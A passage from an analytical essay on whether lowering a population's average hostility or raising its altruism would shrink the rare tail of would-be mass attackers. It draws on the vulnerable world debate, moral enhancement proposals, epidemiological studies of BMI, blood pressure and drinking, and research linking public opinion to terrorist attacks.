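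All these figures rest on the assumption that easy mass destruction is possible. The physicist Michael Nielsen calls technologies that would allow it "recipes for ruin". His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to find capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable. Nielsen once took the friendly view for granted but now has doubts, partly because of a thought experiment about a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start a blaze that spread across the planet, and nothing in their earlier experience would have warned them. If the friendly view is right about Earth, the percentages above still hold for devastating technologies,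 but they apply to a risk that was very small to begin with.

### Cases in which fewer actors matter

Bostrom allows that better preferences would help more when few people have access to the weapon. A new biological technique might for several years require equipment and skills found only in a certain type of laboratory. If 2,000 people worked in such laboratories and one in a million of them belonged to the residual, the expected number of dangerous employees would be 0.002, and halving it would halve the risk almost exactly. Closer screening of applicants could achieve this, but in practice that is a form of access restriction. Bostrom notes that countries don't coordinate their existing controls on dangerous pathogens, so a malicious applicant can look for a laxer country. He adds that the controls focus on samples of organisms, when information is increasingly the greater concern.

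States are another exception. If only two superpowers could launch a devastating first strike and each had a 10% chance of doing so, the risk that at least one would strike would be 19%. Reducing one country's chance to 1% would lower the total to 11%. Bostrom thinks that making a few powerful states more peaceful would be difficult, though easier than changing almost everyone in the residual. He suggests that a nuclear standoff would be much less alarming if the two sides regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

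Extreme actors are almost irrelevant to harms that need mass participation. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a fraction X of their annual income and wrecks civilisation if half the world takes it. The outcome depends on people near the middle of the distribution, so a shift in average values should help most here. Bostrom doubts that it would help much even in this case. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might tempt half the world. If greater altruism doubled the threshold from 1% to 2%, it would prevent disaster only when the saving lay between the two. Greater altruism may help more with real problems of this type, because many get worse gradually and every reduction helps. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* gives climate change and antibiotic resistance as examples of threats that arise from widespread unwillingness to change behaviour.

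### Ćirković's case for shrinking the residual

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković accepts much of Bostrom's framework but argues that the residual is not a fixed set of people, and that policy should address the experiences that bring people into it. He puts particular weight on totalitarianism, meaning both repressive regimes and the ideologies behind them. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysics graduate who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites an alien civilisation to invade Earth.

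Ćirković proposes resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising some of the people they have damaged. Resisting the movements would reduce the number of people who join the residual, and deradicalisation would shorten their stay. If 1,000 people a year joined and stayed for eight years on average, the residual would contain 8,000 people. He adds that surveillance meant to catch dangerous people could become oppressive and radicalise more people. If preventive policing stopped nine attacks in ten but doubled the size of the residual, the expected number of successful attacks would fall to a fifth of its previous level instead of a tenth.

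He agrees that the residual may never reach zero, but gives two reasons to shrink it anyway. First, shrinking it gives us more time, as the doubled wait in the single-success case shows. Second, even a devastating technology probably requires some minimum number of actors to coordinate. If five willing people had to meet by chance, halving the number of willing people would cut the number of possible teams of five by a factor of about 32. But organised groups recruit and train their members, so the number of real teams would probably fall by much less.

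The weak point is the claim that totalitarianism produces a significant fraction of the residual. Ćirković supports it with a novel and a body of political theory but doesn't estimate the fraction. Even in the novel, the heroine's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. Ćirković's other proposal is to map possible technologies in advance so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones. If it worked, it would also replace some guesswork about K with evidence.

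### Moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu start from nearly the same premise as Bostrom but reach a different conclusion. They argue that even if only a tiny fraction of humanity wants to cause large-scale harm, a huge population is bound to include some of these people "unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced". In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2013) expect that perhaps millions of people will acquire the power to destroy life on Earth this century. They doubt that education alone can make people moral enough, and propose adding genetic or other biological methods. In a review of their book *Unfit for the Future*, Crompton (2014) reports that they discuss oxytocin and serotonin as possible drugs and also see a need for stronger security, even though it would reduce privacy.

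Persson and Savulescu disagree with Bostrom mostly about how large a change is achievable. Bostrom considers halving the residual and finds the benefit small. Persson and Savulescu want to erase immorality or reduce it substantially. They call this necessary for removing the danger but do not claim it would be sufficient. In *Unfit for the future*, an article drawn from the book, Savulescu and Persson (2012) admit that the research is in its infancy and may not produce results in time, or at all. They do not show that a drug could achieve the enormous reduction needed to guard against a weapon that has to succeed only once.

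A kinder population might also contain more people willing to stop the few extreme actors who remain, but they would have to stop every attack, because a destroyer has to succeed only once. Persson and Savulescu make this argument in answer to the philosopher John Harris, who said that a good person could save the world as quickly as a bad one could destroy it, by killing the would-be destroyer. If defenders stop 99% of attempts, 100 independent attempts still carry a 63% risk that at least one gets through.

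Harris raises a stronger objection about mistakes. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), he argues that much of moral enhancement must consist of cognitive enhancement, and he considers incompetence among people with access to dangerous weapons a problem alongside wickedness. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, likewise holds that an agent can cause a catastrophe with a powerful technology through "error or terror". Suppose a world can expect three catastrophes on average, two from malice and one from error. Removing all the malice would lower the risk of at least one catastrophe from 95% to 63%. Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence and negligence may be just as much of a problem.

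Any voluntary programme would struggle with uptake. Persson and Savulescu themselves recognised that the people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to accept it, as the Prindle Institute's *Too Clever for Our Own Good?* recounts. If a perfectly effective drug reached everyone except 4,000 of the 8,000 remaining extreme actors, the average would improve enormously, but the reconstructed formula would give only a 7.7% cut in risk. A compulsory programme that reached 99% of the 8,000 would leave 80 and cut the risk by 51%. *Lone Wolf Terrorists and the Impotence of Moral Enhancement* (2018) disputes the duty to enhance one's friends and neighbours. Indeed, making them kinder would not change a solitary attacker's disposition unless it changed how they treated or watched over that person.

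In *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* (2017), the philosopher Phil Torres argues that the treatment could reduce the threat from some kinds of malicious agent and make others considerably more dangerous, and concludes that it should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) lists kinds of agent that make this plausible. Someone who simply wants to kill as many people as possible before dying might be less willing to do so if they had more empathy. But apocalyptic terrorists believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved, and some future ecoterrorists may see human extinction as necessary to save the biosphere. Savulescu and Persson hope that enhancement will make people treat non-human animals better, but stronger concern for animals could strengthen an ecoterrorist's motive to kill.

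Suppose the residual contains 6,000 people who want to kill for the sake of killing and 2,000 who think destruction is morally required. If enhancement cut the first group by 90% and doubled the second, the residual would fall from 8,000 to 4,600, and the reconstructed formula would give a 6% cut in risk. If each group had started with 4,000 people, the same changes would increase the residual from 8,000 to 8,400.

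## Whether tails move with averages in measured health and behaviour

The strongest evidence against the share claim comes from health researchers' measurements of traits such as blood pressure and body weight in many millions of people. Populations with lower averages usually have far fewer people with very high values.

Rose and Day (1990), in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, reanalysed data on adults from 52 populations in 32 countries. For each population, they compared the average of a trait with the share of people at or above a fixed cut-off, whom they called "deviant" in a purely statistical sense. A correlation of 1 would mean that the shares rose in an exact straight line with the averages, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

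| Trait | Cut-off for a high value | Correlation between the average and the share of high values |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 140 mm of mercury | 0.85 |
| Body mass index (BMI) | 30 | 0.94 |
| Alcohol | 300 ml a week | 0.97 |
| Sodium | 250 mmol a day | 0.78 |

BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and a value of 30 or more counts as obesity.

Rose and Day concluded that the distributions of such traits "move up and down as a whole". In *Association between population mean and distribution of deviance in demographic surveys*, Razak, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) recount Rose's explanation that some forces within a population make people differ while others keep them alike, and that the balance holds the spread fairly steady as the average moves. Doctors had usually tried to prevent disease by finding and treating the people at highest risk. Rose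 instead proposed a "population strategy" of lowering the level of a risk factor in everybody.

Rose and Day suspected that aggression works the same way. They described football hooligans as the tail of a society that encourages less conspicuous aggression in everyone else. They had no measurements of aggression, but if they were right, a campaign that made ordinary people gentler would also reduce the number of killers.

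### How much the tail changes

The share claim is about how steep the line is, whereas a correlation measures how closely the points follow it. A later study of BMI gives better figures for the slope. In *Heterogeneous contributions of change in population distribution of body mass index*, Iurilli, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used height and weight measurements from 132.6 million adults to estimate what would happen among women in their fifties if their average BMI rose by one unit from 25. Obesity would become 21% to 46% more common, depending on the region, and severe obesity (a BMI of 35 or more) 30% to 59% more common.

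The share claim is clearly false here. Severe obesity, the rarer condition, rises by a larger percentage than obesity, as it would under a bell curve. But in East and Southeast Asia, the region with the highest figures, it rises less than a bell curve implies. A bell curve that produced the 46% rise in obesity there would produce a rise of about 86% in severe obesity, but the estimated rise was 59%.

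### Whether the tail drives the average

People in the tail count towards the average, so the average and the size of the tail could be correlated even if nobody else changed. Suppose ordinary drinkers in every country have five drinks a week and heavy drinkers have 50. A country where 10% of drinkers are heavy would average 9.5 drinks, and a country where 20% are heavy would average 14. The average would perfectly predict the share of heavy drinkers, but getting ordinary drinkers to drink less would not affect the heavy drinkers.

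Poikolainen, in *Does the total alcohol consumption in a population determine the number...*, calls this possibility "the tail wagging the dog" and notes that comparisons at a single time cannot establish the direction of causation. The objection applies especially to drinking because a minority drinks so much of the alcohol. In Rossow's study of African countries, 10% to 15% of drinkers consumed more than twice the average.

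Rose and Day tried to correct for the problem by leaving out the people with high values, recalculating each average and correlating it with the share they had left out. In the invented example, the recalculated average would be five drinks everywhere and the correlation would vanish. When Razak and colleagues applied the same correction to BMI, the correlations weakened but did not disappear. Some of the original correlation for common conditions therefore arose because the tail was included in the average. People with a trait found in 32 per million have almost no effect on the average, so including them would add almost nothing to the correlation.

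### One country over time

Rose and Day compared different countries at one time, and Rose assumed that a single country would change over time in the same way. Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, objected that he had no data on this. In Mississippi between 1990 and 2003, they found a correlation of 0.93 between average BMI and obesity, almost the same as Rose and Day's figure. But the curve changed shape as it moved, becoming more lopsided as the upper end stretched much further than the lower end. They suggest that body size follows something like a lognormal distribution, in which the average and the number of extreme values can rise together while the lower end barely moves.

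Razak, Davey Smith and Subramanian (2016), in *The Idea of Uniform Change*, also found considerable evidence that BMI distributions widen over time. Figures in the 2018 study by Razak and colleagues show that in low- and middle-income countries, the SD grew by about 0.3 units for each unit that the average rose. If the curve otherwise kept its shape, then for each one-unit rise in the average, a woman two SDs above it would gain 1.6 units, a woman two SDs below it would gain 0.4, and a woman 3.3 SDs below it would gain nothing.

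Larger studies of change over time mostly support Rose. *Contributions of mean and shape of blood pressure distribution to worldwide trends* combines 1,018 studies of 88.6 million people and compares 1985–94 with 2005–16. In most regions where high blood pressure became less common, the fall in the average accounted for at least 60% of the improvement. Most of the rest came from a thinner upper tail at any given average. Medical treatment probably contributed, since treating people with high readings thins the tail without much effect on the average. Among men in sub-Saharan Africa, high blood pressure became slightly less common while the average rose.

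Iurilli and colleagues found that the rise in average BMI between 1985 and 2016 accounted for over three-quarters of the increase in obesity in the regions where obesity grew most. Its contribution to the increase in severe obesity was smaller, at 53% to 90% of its contribution to obesity as a whole, depending on the region. The average was therefore a poorer guide to the more extreme condition, even though both conditions are common.

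### When the average moves away from the tail

A campaign against hostility is meant to move the average away from a harmful tail, so hunger is a better comparison than rising obesity, where the average moves towards one. As a poor country's average weight rises, its typical resident moves further from dangerous thinness, but the thinnest people may or may not gain weight too.

In 2018, Razak and colleagues used surveys of 524,380 women in 65 low- and middle-income countries to examine whether tails move with averages. Their measure, r², is the fraction of the variation between countries that the average accounts for.

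| Condition | BMI | r² with average BMI | Change in the share of women affected, per unit rise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | above 30 | 0.93 | up 4.2 percentage points |
| Underweight | below 18.5 | 0.67 | down 2.7 points |
| Severe chronic energy deficiency | below 16 | 0.38 | down 0.32 points |

The last column makes the link with severe energy deficiency look weaker than it is. If 1% of a country's women were that thin, a drop of 0.32 percentage points would be a reduction of about a third. The condition was also nearly absent in the countries with the highest averages. These comparisons are therefore evidence against the share claim at both ends of the distribution, although the average predicts extreme thinness much less reliably than it predicts obesity.

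Trends within countries are less encouraging. Razak and colleagues report that severe energy deficiency did not decline in 60% of low- and middle-income countries over more than a decade, while obesity increased in 90% of them. Iurilli and colleagues found that underweight in sub-Saharan Africa and in East and Southeast Asia changed by 20% to 80% less than they expected from the rise in average BMI. They suggest that economic growth may not have sufficiently reached the poorest people, who in this respect resemble the closed sect that the campaign never reached in the invented city. But poor groups are not always left behind. In South Asia, underweight fell substantially, and the rise in average BMI accounted for more than 82% of the fall.

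Razak and colleagues caution that rare conditions probably affect the average less than common ones do, which may explain part of the difference in r². Rarity can't explain all of it, because the link was weaker for underweight and moderate anaemia than for obesity even when the conditions were about equally common. Sampling error may add to the difference. The surveys averaged about 8,000 women per country, so a condition affecting one woman in 200 would turn up in only about 40 of them.

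### Whether heavy drinkers follow everyone else

Drinking is more like violence than blood pressure is, because it is a behaviour and people influence one another's drinking. In the 1950s the French researcher Sully Ledermann noticed that deaths from liver cirrhosis were correlated with a population's average alcohol consumption. This was puzzling because ordinary drinkers did not die of cirrhosis, and most experts thought alcoholics were a fundamentally different group, which would make the population a mixture in the terms used here. Ledermann proposed instead that the distribution of drinking always has the same form, so that heavy drinking rises and falls with the average.

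Researchers now call this the total consumption model or single distribution theory. *The use of epidemiology in alcohol research* describes one of the main pieces of evidence for it, that no clear boundary separates alcoholics from other drinkers.

The Norwegian sociologist Ole-Jørgen Skog added a mechanism in 1985. In his account, as summarised in *The theory of collectivity of drinking cultures* (Raninen and Livingston, 2020), people adjust their drinking to their companions, who adjust to their own companions, until nearly everyone influences nearly everyone else. Skog thought that when the average rose, light and medium drinkers would increase their consumption by a larger percentage than heavy drinkers. If the same holds in reverse, heavy drinkers should also drink less when the average falls, but their consumption should fall by a smaller percentage.

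Alcohol consumption in Sweden has dropped by more than a fifth since 2004, according to *Self-reported alcohol habits 2004–2024* (2025), a report by the Swedish Council for Information on Alcohol and Other Drugs (CAN). *Drinking behaviors of large groups*, a set of Swedish studies, found that every group of drinkers cut down when the average fell. The heaviest drinkers reduced their intake by the largest amount but the smallest percentage, much as Skog's theory suggests. Among young people, the top 10% of drinkers accounted for 37.5% of the total decline.

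Rossow, Mäkelä and Kerr (2014) found similar results in *The collectivity of changes in alcohol consumption revisited*, which covers periods of 30 to 40 years in three countries. Average drinking rose in Finland and Norway and fell in the United States. In all three, the share of heavy drinkers and consumption at every level changed in the same direction as the average. Because these changes occurred within countries, they avoid the main objection to Rose and Day's comparison.

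A national average can still combine opposite trends. IQ's *Risky drinking among young men has halved in 20 years* (2025), based on Swedish public health statistics, reports that risky drinking nearly halved among people aged 16 to 29 but increased among those over 45. Raninen and Livingston note that some researchers call a smaller percentage change among heavy drinkers "soft collectivity", while others treat it as evidence against Skog's theory. Even a smaller percentage cut would mean that heavy drinkers were drinking less, which is enough to count against the share claim.

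In some cases heavy drinkers did not follow the average. British consumption per person has fallen by 18% since 2004, while the rate of deaths caused specifically by alcohol has risen by 6%. Holmes, Ally and colleagues (2019), in *The collectivity of British alcohol consumption trends across different temporal processes*, looked for an explanation in surveys of 175,986 drinkers between 1984 and 2011. They found periods in which lighter drinkers cut down and heavier drinkers drank more. In one comparison among women, consumption rose by 11% at the median and by 28% at the 99th percentile, while lighter drinkers consumed less. The surveys are stronger evidence than the deaths alone, because liver disease can take many years to develop.

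Tran, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in self-reported alcohol consumption at high and low consumption*, found a sharper split between the average and the tail in Lithuania. Between 2015 and 2020, drinkers' average intake fell from 11.5 to 10.7 centilitres of pure alcohol a day. Among the top tenth it rose from 29.3 to 39.2 centilitres, while the next tenth drank slightly less than before. The SD increased by almost half, which outweighed the lower average at the top. But the top tenth in 2020 contained fewer than 100 people, only 38% of those approached took part, and the pandemic had disrupted social life. The result shows that the tail can move against the average, but not that this is common.

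Most of these shifts did not result from a deliberate programme. *17 Is the New 15*, a paper on Swedish teenagers, says that the decline in youth drinking remains unexplained. Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, introduced in 2018, is a better test of intervention. *An investigation into patterns of Alcohol drinking in Scotland* found that average consumption fell from 10.5 units a week before the policy to about 9.4 in 2018–2021, but the reduction was statistically significant only among moderate drinkers. Heavier drinkers may also have cut down, but by an amount too small or too variable for the survey to detect. Still, the study gives no reason to assume that a policy that lowers the average will affect the heaviest drinkers equally.

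### How far into the tail these studies reach

The "extreme" groups in these studies are large. Between 40% and 57% of men aged 50 to 79 had high blood pressure in 2005–16, depending on the region. Severe obesity affected 12% to 18% of older women in several regions. Even the rarest groups, such as women with severe energy deficiency or the top 1% of British drinkers, include up to about one person in a hundred. Killers in the invented city are about 300 times rarer than that.

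For groups of this size, the share claim is usually false. When the average improves, the tail normally shrinks, though often by less than it would if everybody shifted equally. This gives some reason to expect the same of moderately hostile people, but it is much weaker evidence about a trait found in one person in a million. A separate group that small would make up only one ten-thousandth of a 1% tail, so it could stay unchanged without visibly weakening any of the correlations above. Even the 132.6 million adults in Iurilli and colleagues' data would include only about 130 such people, scattered across 2,033 studies.

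Part of the case for Rose's strategy also depends on harm being spread along the whole distribution. *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention* cites an estimate that as much as three-quarters of the social disability related to depression occurs in people whose scores are too low for a diagnosis. A small improvement in everyone's depression scores would therefore do a lot of good even if the most depressed people did not change. Lowering average hostility may also have benefits, but it prevents massacres only if it changes the few people who would commit them.

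Skog's mechanism works through personal ties, so it might spread a change to the most extreme actors. But he made it conditional on "certain structural requirements", which a solitary attacker or a closed group may not meet because they have few ties to anyone else.

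## Attitude surveys set against counts of terrorist attacks

Terrorists are much rarer than heavy drinkers or severely obese people, so terrorism is a harder test of whether the extremes of a population shift with its average. Researchers comparing opinion polls with counts of attacks find that extreme opinions are far more common than extreme acts, but that attacks are more frequent where public opinion is more hostile.

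### Radical opinions and radical acts

The two-pyramids model of radicalisation ranks what people believe separately from what they do. The psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, give each pyramid four levels:

| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | feel a personal moral duty to take up violence for the cause | attack civilians |
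| Third | justify violence for the cause | break the law for the cause |
| Second | believe in the cause but do not justify violence | take legal political action |
| Base | do not care about the cause | do nothing |

People can skip levels, and their place in one pyramid does not determine their place in the other. A person can feel a duty to fight and do nothing, or help with a bombing because a brother asked. In *The ABC Model*, McCauley (2020) admits that it was a mistake to have once used a single pyramid, with sympathisers near the base and attackers at the top. The distinction matters because polls measure opinions, whereas the scores in the invented city measured how strongly people leaned towards killing.

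McCauley and Moskalenko's main evidence for the model is that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. In polls, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain thought that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that this represents about 50,000 adults in each country, compared with perhaps a few hundred people who took part in jihadist violence. If that number were 500, it would be 1% of the 50,000.

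In *QAnon*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) apply the same arithmetic to a different ideology, the conspiracy theory that satanic paedophiles secretly control governments and the media. Some QAnon followers joined the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

| Opinion | People who hold it | People who acted | Actors per 100,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Muslims who regard jihad as a personal moral duty | 64,500 | fewer than 100, in 2016–2018 | fewer than 155 |
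| US adults who agree with QAnon's central claim | 36 million | 56, up to February 2021 | 0.16 |

The first row uses 3% of 2.15 million adults, which is 64,500, although Moskalenko and McCauley give the number as 75,000. The 3% is uncertain because one of the polls behind it had only 211 respondents. About six of them gave that answer, so the true share could be from 1% to 6%. "Never" is also too strong, because the count covers only three years. If new people became involved at the same rate for 30 years, the total would reach about 1,000, or 1.6% of the 64,500.

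The QAnon figure is so low partly because the question was different. Respondents said whether they believed that a group of satanic elites was trying to control politics and the media, but not whether violence against this group would be justified. Many of the 36 million may therefore belong near the base of the opinion pyramid.

McCauley and Moskalenko also point out that some people act before they hold radical ideas, or without ever holding them. People join militant groups to avenge a personal wrong, to follow someone they love, to gain status or excitement, or to escape loneliness or other troubles. Others join gradually, through a series of small favours. The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman described jihadists who joined through friends and relatives and adopted the ideology only afterwards. This evidence is mostly case histories, which show that the pattern exists but not how common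 it is.

Whether people act on extreme opinions also depends on opportunity. Humam al-Balawi, a doctor, praised jihad online for months without taking part in it. Then Jordanian intelligence officers sent him to Pakistan to make contact with al-Qaeda, and militants there offered him a bomb vest. He wrote that he would be ashamed to refuse it, and he used it to kill several CIA officers in Afghanistan.

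Solitary attackers fit the model less well. Clayton Waagner, an opponent of abortion, twice shut down clinics across the United States with letters containing fake anthrax. No group recruited him, and he decided to act while holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter and thinking of aborted foetuses. McCauley and Moskalenko accept that cases like this challenge their model, because a radical opinion combined with strong emotion seems to have led directly to action.

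### Why rare action does not make opinion irrelevant

Opinion could matter a great deal even if the 99% figure is correct. Suppose 80 of 100 attackers in a population of 2.15 million come from the 64,500 people who feel a duty to fight. More than 99.8% of that group never attack anyone, but its members are still about 130 times as likely to attack as everyone else. If a campaign halved the group, and the people who left it became no more dangerous than average, the number of attackers would fall from 100 to about 60.

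If attackers instead came evenly from the whole population, the same campaign would achieve nothing. The proportion of radicals who act is tiny in both cases, so researchers need to know the proportion of attackers who were radicals first to tell the cases apart.

Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, conclude that most people who commit radical acts hold radical attitudes, but fewer than 1% of people with such attitudes ever turn to violence. Their meta-analysis combines the results of 127 studies from wealthy democracies. Radical attitudes correlated at 0.48 with the intention to commit radical acts and at 0.30 with the acts themselves.

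A correlation of 0.30 is higher than a survey of the general population could produce for terrorism. If 5% of people justify attacks and one in 10,000 carries one out, the correlation is only 0.04 even if every attacker comes from the 5%. The studies must therefore have examined more common acts than terrorism or deliberately included a large number of offenders. Either way, the 0.30 can't be used to predict how many attacks a change in opinion would prevent.

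Wolfowicz and colleagues also compared which personal characteristics go with attitudes and which go with acts:

| Characteristic | Correlation with radical attitudes | Correlation with radical acts |
|---|---|---|
| Being male | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Being unemployed | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Having deviant or radical friends | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Having a criminal history | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Seeking thrills or risks | 0.31 | 0.19 |

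Correlations are usually smaller for acts than for attitudes, because acts are rarer. The first three characteristics therefore stand out as possible reasons why only some radicals act, though the correlation for friends drops to 0.18 without one influential study. Previous imprisonment had the highest correlation with radical acts, at 0.63, but this was based on only two samples. If unemployment and criminal friends help turn opinions into attacks, a campaign that changed only opinions would leave those influences in place.

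Most of the studies measured everything at one time, so they cannot establish what came first. Someone may adopt radical attitudes to justify a radical act they have already committed. Few studies of radical intentions have included people who had been violent. *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries, plus 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons. In both groups, willingness to use violence was strongest among people who found moral excuses for it and whose devotion to a cause was rigid and compulsive. This is some evidence that offenders differ from other people in degree rather than in kind, but it concerns the prisoners' present intentions, not the reasons for their past crimes.

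In McCauley's polls of American Muslims, the share who saw the war on terrorism as a war on Islam fell from 47% in January 2016 to 32% in October. The share who thought suicide bombing was often or sometimes justified was 10% in January and 9% in October. Although the milder opinion seems to have become less common while the extreme one held steady, each poll had only a little over 200 respondents, so the polls could easily have missed a one-third fall in the extreme opinion, to about 7%.

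### Disapproval of foreign leaders and attacks on their citizens

Comparing countries avoids the need to find individual attackers in a survey. The economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková used this approach to test whether people from one country attack another country's citizens more often when the public at home disapproves of the other country's leaders. The working paper version, *Attitudes and Action* (Krueger 2009), describes the data and method.

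The opinion data came from the Gallup World Poll of 2006 and 2007. Each year, interviewers asked roughly 1,000 people per country whether they approved or disapproved of the job performance of the leaders of nine powers: the United States, Britain, Russia, Germany, France, Canada, Japan, China and India. The analysis covered 18 countries in or near the Middle East and North Africa, including Turkey, Pakistan and Israel. Disapproval ranged from 13% among Moroccans asked about Canada's leaders to 92% among Cypriots asked about America's.

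Krueger and Malečková took their attack data from a US government database covering January 2004 to August 2008. For each of the 18 countries, they counted attacks in which groups or individuals from that country hit people or property from one of the nine powers, whether or not the attackers meant to hit them. They weighted all attacks equally, however many people were killed or injured.

Eighteen countries and nine powers make 162 pairs, but Gallup had not asked about Canada and India in every country, which left 144. These pairs accounted for 952 attacks, 841 of them by groups from Pakistan on Indian targets. No other pair had more than 13. Krueger and Malečková left the Pakistan–India pair out of their main analysis because it was so extreme and because a different process might be at work between neighbours. Of the remaining 143 pairs, 27 accounted for all 111 remaining attacks, and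 116 had none.

Their statistical model treats the expected number of attacks as an exponential function of disapproval and other factors:

expected attacks = exp(b × disapproval + other factors)

The other factors include the distance between the two capitals and each country's population, income and civil liberties. The estimate for b was 3.30, with disapproval measured from 0 to 1. A rise of 20 percentage points in disapproval therefore increases expected attacks by 93%, since exp(0.2 × 3.30) is 1.93.

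A second version of the model gives each of the 18 countries its own baseline. It compares, for example, how often Saudi attackers hit the powers that Saudis dislike more with how often they hit the ones Saudis dislike less. This removes the effect of anything that makes a country produce more terrorism against every target, such as extremist schooling. The increase was still 82%.

Leaving out the Pakistan–India pair made the result smaller. With the pair included, b rises to 3.75 in the first version, so a 20-point rise in disapproval goes with about 112% more attacks. In the second version, b rises to 3.50 and the increase is about 101%. The result also didn't depend on any single country of origin. When Krueger and Malečková removed the 18 countries one at a time, the increase stayed between about 60% and 144%.

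The result is less secure in other respects. In the version with separate baselines, the link with disapproval was no longer statistically significant when the outcome was only whether a pair had any attacks at all. The working paper also prints the same standard error, 1.67, for both main estimates. With that standard error, the 82% result would not meet the usual standard for significance, but the text reports it as highly significant, so one of the two is probably a misprint.

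### Two ways in which public opinion could matter

Krueger and Malečková drew two diagrams of what might explain their result. Both show how a population is distributed along a scale of hostility to a foreign country, with a threshold, C, beyond which a person would join a terrorist group.

In the first diagram, the foreign country does something unpopular and the whole curve moves towards greater hostility, so the typical person becomes more hostile and many more people pass C. Attacks increase because there are more willing attackers, and perhaps also because more people support them.

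In the second case, the typical person's hostility increases even more, but the number of people beyond C stays the same. Attacks can then increase only if the existing extremists get more help. More of their neighbours might give them money, hide them, or treat them as heroes.

The Gallup data fit either diagram. Respondents could only approve or disapprove, so someone who found American policy mildly annoying gave the same answer as someone ready to die fighting it. The poll shows how many people fall on each side of a point near the middle of the curve, but not the curve's shape beyond C. The policy implications differ, as Krueger notes. If hostile opinion produces recruits, governments should focus on disrupting recruitment, and if it produces donors, they should focus on disrupting finance.

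In the second diagram, better average opinion would leave just as many extreme actors, but they would carry out fewer attacks because fewer people would help them. The share claim is therefore true, but the harm claim is false. The earlier examples did not include this effect because every extreme actor in them acted alone. The effect applies to organisations that need money and hiding places, but a solitary attacker with a cheap weapon would lose little if public sympathy disappeared.

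The size of the effect gives a rough clue about which diagram is closer to the truth. If hostility follows a bell curve, a rise in disapproval from 45% to 65% means everyone became more hostile by about half an SD. A shift of that size, equal and opposite to the one in the invented city, would increase the number of people beyond 4 SDs more than sevenfold. Attacks rose by an estimated 93%, and even the upper end of the uncertainty around that estimate is an increase of only about 270%, or less than fourfold. A uniform shift of a bell curve could produce a 93% rise in willing attackers only if the threshold were about one SD above the average, and then one person in six would be willing to join a terrorist group.

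So either the most hostile people move less than everyone else, or hostility has a heavier tail than a bell curve, or something other than willingness, perhaps policing or a shortage of weapons, limits the number of attacks. Errors in the polls would also make the link between attitudes and attacks look weaker than it is. The comparison is evidence against a large uniform shift in a bell curve, but not against a smaller increase in the number of extremists.

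Either diagram contradicts the idea that terrorists are a fringe whose activity is unrelated to what their compatriots think. If that were true, attacks should be no more common against disliked powers than against tolerated ones. But public opinion may not be the cause. An invasion or a bombing campaign could anger ordinary people and future terrorists separately. A power with many companies and aid workers in the region might also attract more disapproval while giving attackers more targets. Giving each country of origin its own baseline does not remove these influences, because each is specific to one pair of country and power.

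Attacks might also affect opinion. The polls date from 2006 and 2007, but the attack data start in 2004, so some of the attacks happened before the polls. A government that retaliates harshly after an attack may become more unpopular in the attackers' country. McCauley and Moskalenko call this "jujitsu politics" and describe it as a deliberate terrorist strategy of using a state's overreaction to win supporters.

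McCauley and Moskalenko (2026), in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, call for more attention to perceived mass opinion, which can encourage or discourage political violence. A person at the top of the opinion pyramid might hold back from an attack if friends and neighbours would be disgusted, and go ahead if they would be proud. A change in average opinion could then reduce attacks even if the most extreme people kept their opinions.

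Losing public support can also make a group more dangerous. The sociologist Donatella della Porta studied underground left-wing groups in Italy and Germany, right-wing groups in Italy, Basque nationalists and al-Qaeda. As McCauley and Moskalenko recount, she found that small cells became more extreme once cut off from sympathisers, and cared more about protecting and avenging their members than about their original cause. State pressure also tends to drive out a movement's less committed members, which removes moderating voices. On the two diagrams, the middle of the curve would move away from violence while a few people beyond C moved further out.

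### Later tests

Malečková and Stanišić (2011), in *Public opinion and terrorist acts*, used a 2007 Pew Research Center survey whose questions come closer to measuring extreme views. It asked people in 16 countries of the Middle East, Africa and Asia whether they had a favourable opinion of various foreign powers, and whether suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was ever justified. More attacks on a foreign power came from countries where a larger share of the public both disliked that power and said suicide bombing could be justified.

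Believing that suicide bombing can be justified and disliking a particular power reinforced each other. According to a research brief from the Prague economics institute CERGE-EI (2012), a one-standard-deviation increase in justification of suicide bombing was associated with 28.5% more attacks on the powers that people disliked least, but 266% more on the powers they disliked most. Believing that violence can be justified seems to matter mainly when people have a particular enemy in mind. A campaign might reduce attacks by changing either opinion.

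On average, 23% of the people surveyed justified suicide bombing. That amounts to many millions of people across the 16 countries, almost none of whom became terrorists. National averages can also be badly misleading. Pakistan had the second-lowest level of justification, after Egypt, yet groups from Pakistan carried out the 841 attacks on Indian targets in the earlier data. The brief does not establish whether people with both opinions supply money or recruits, so it is still unclear which of the two diagrams is correct.

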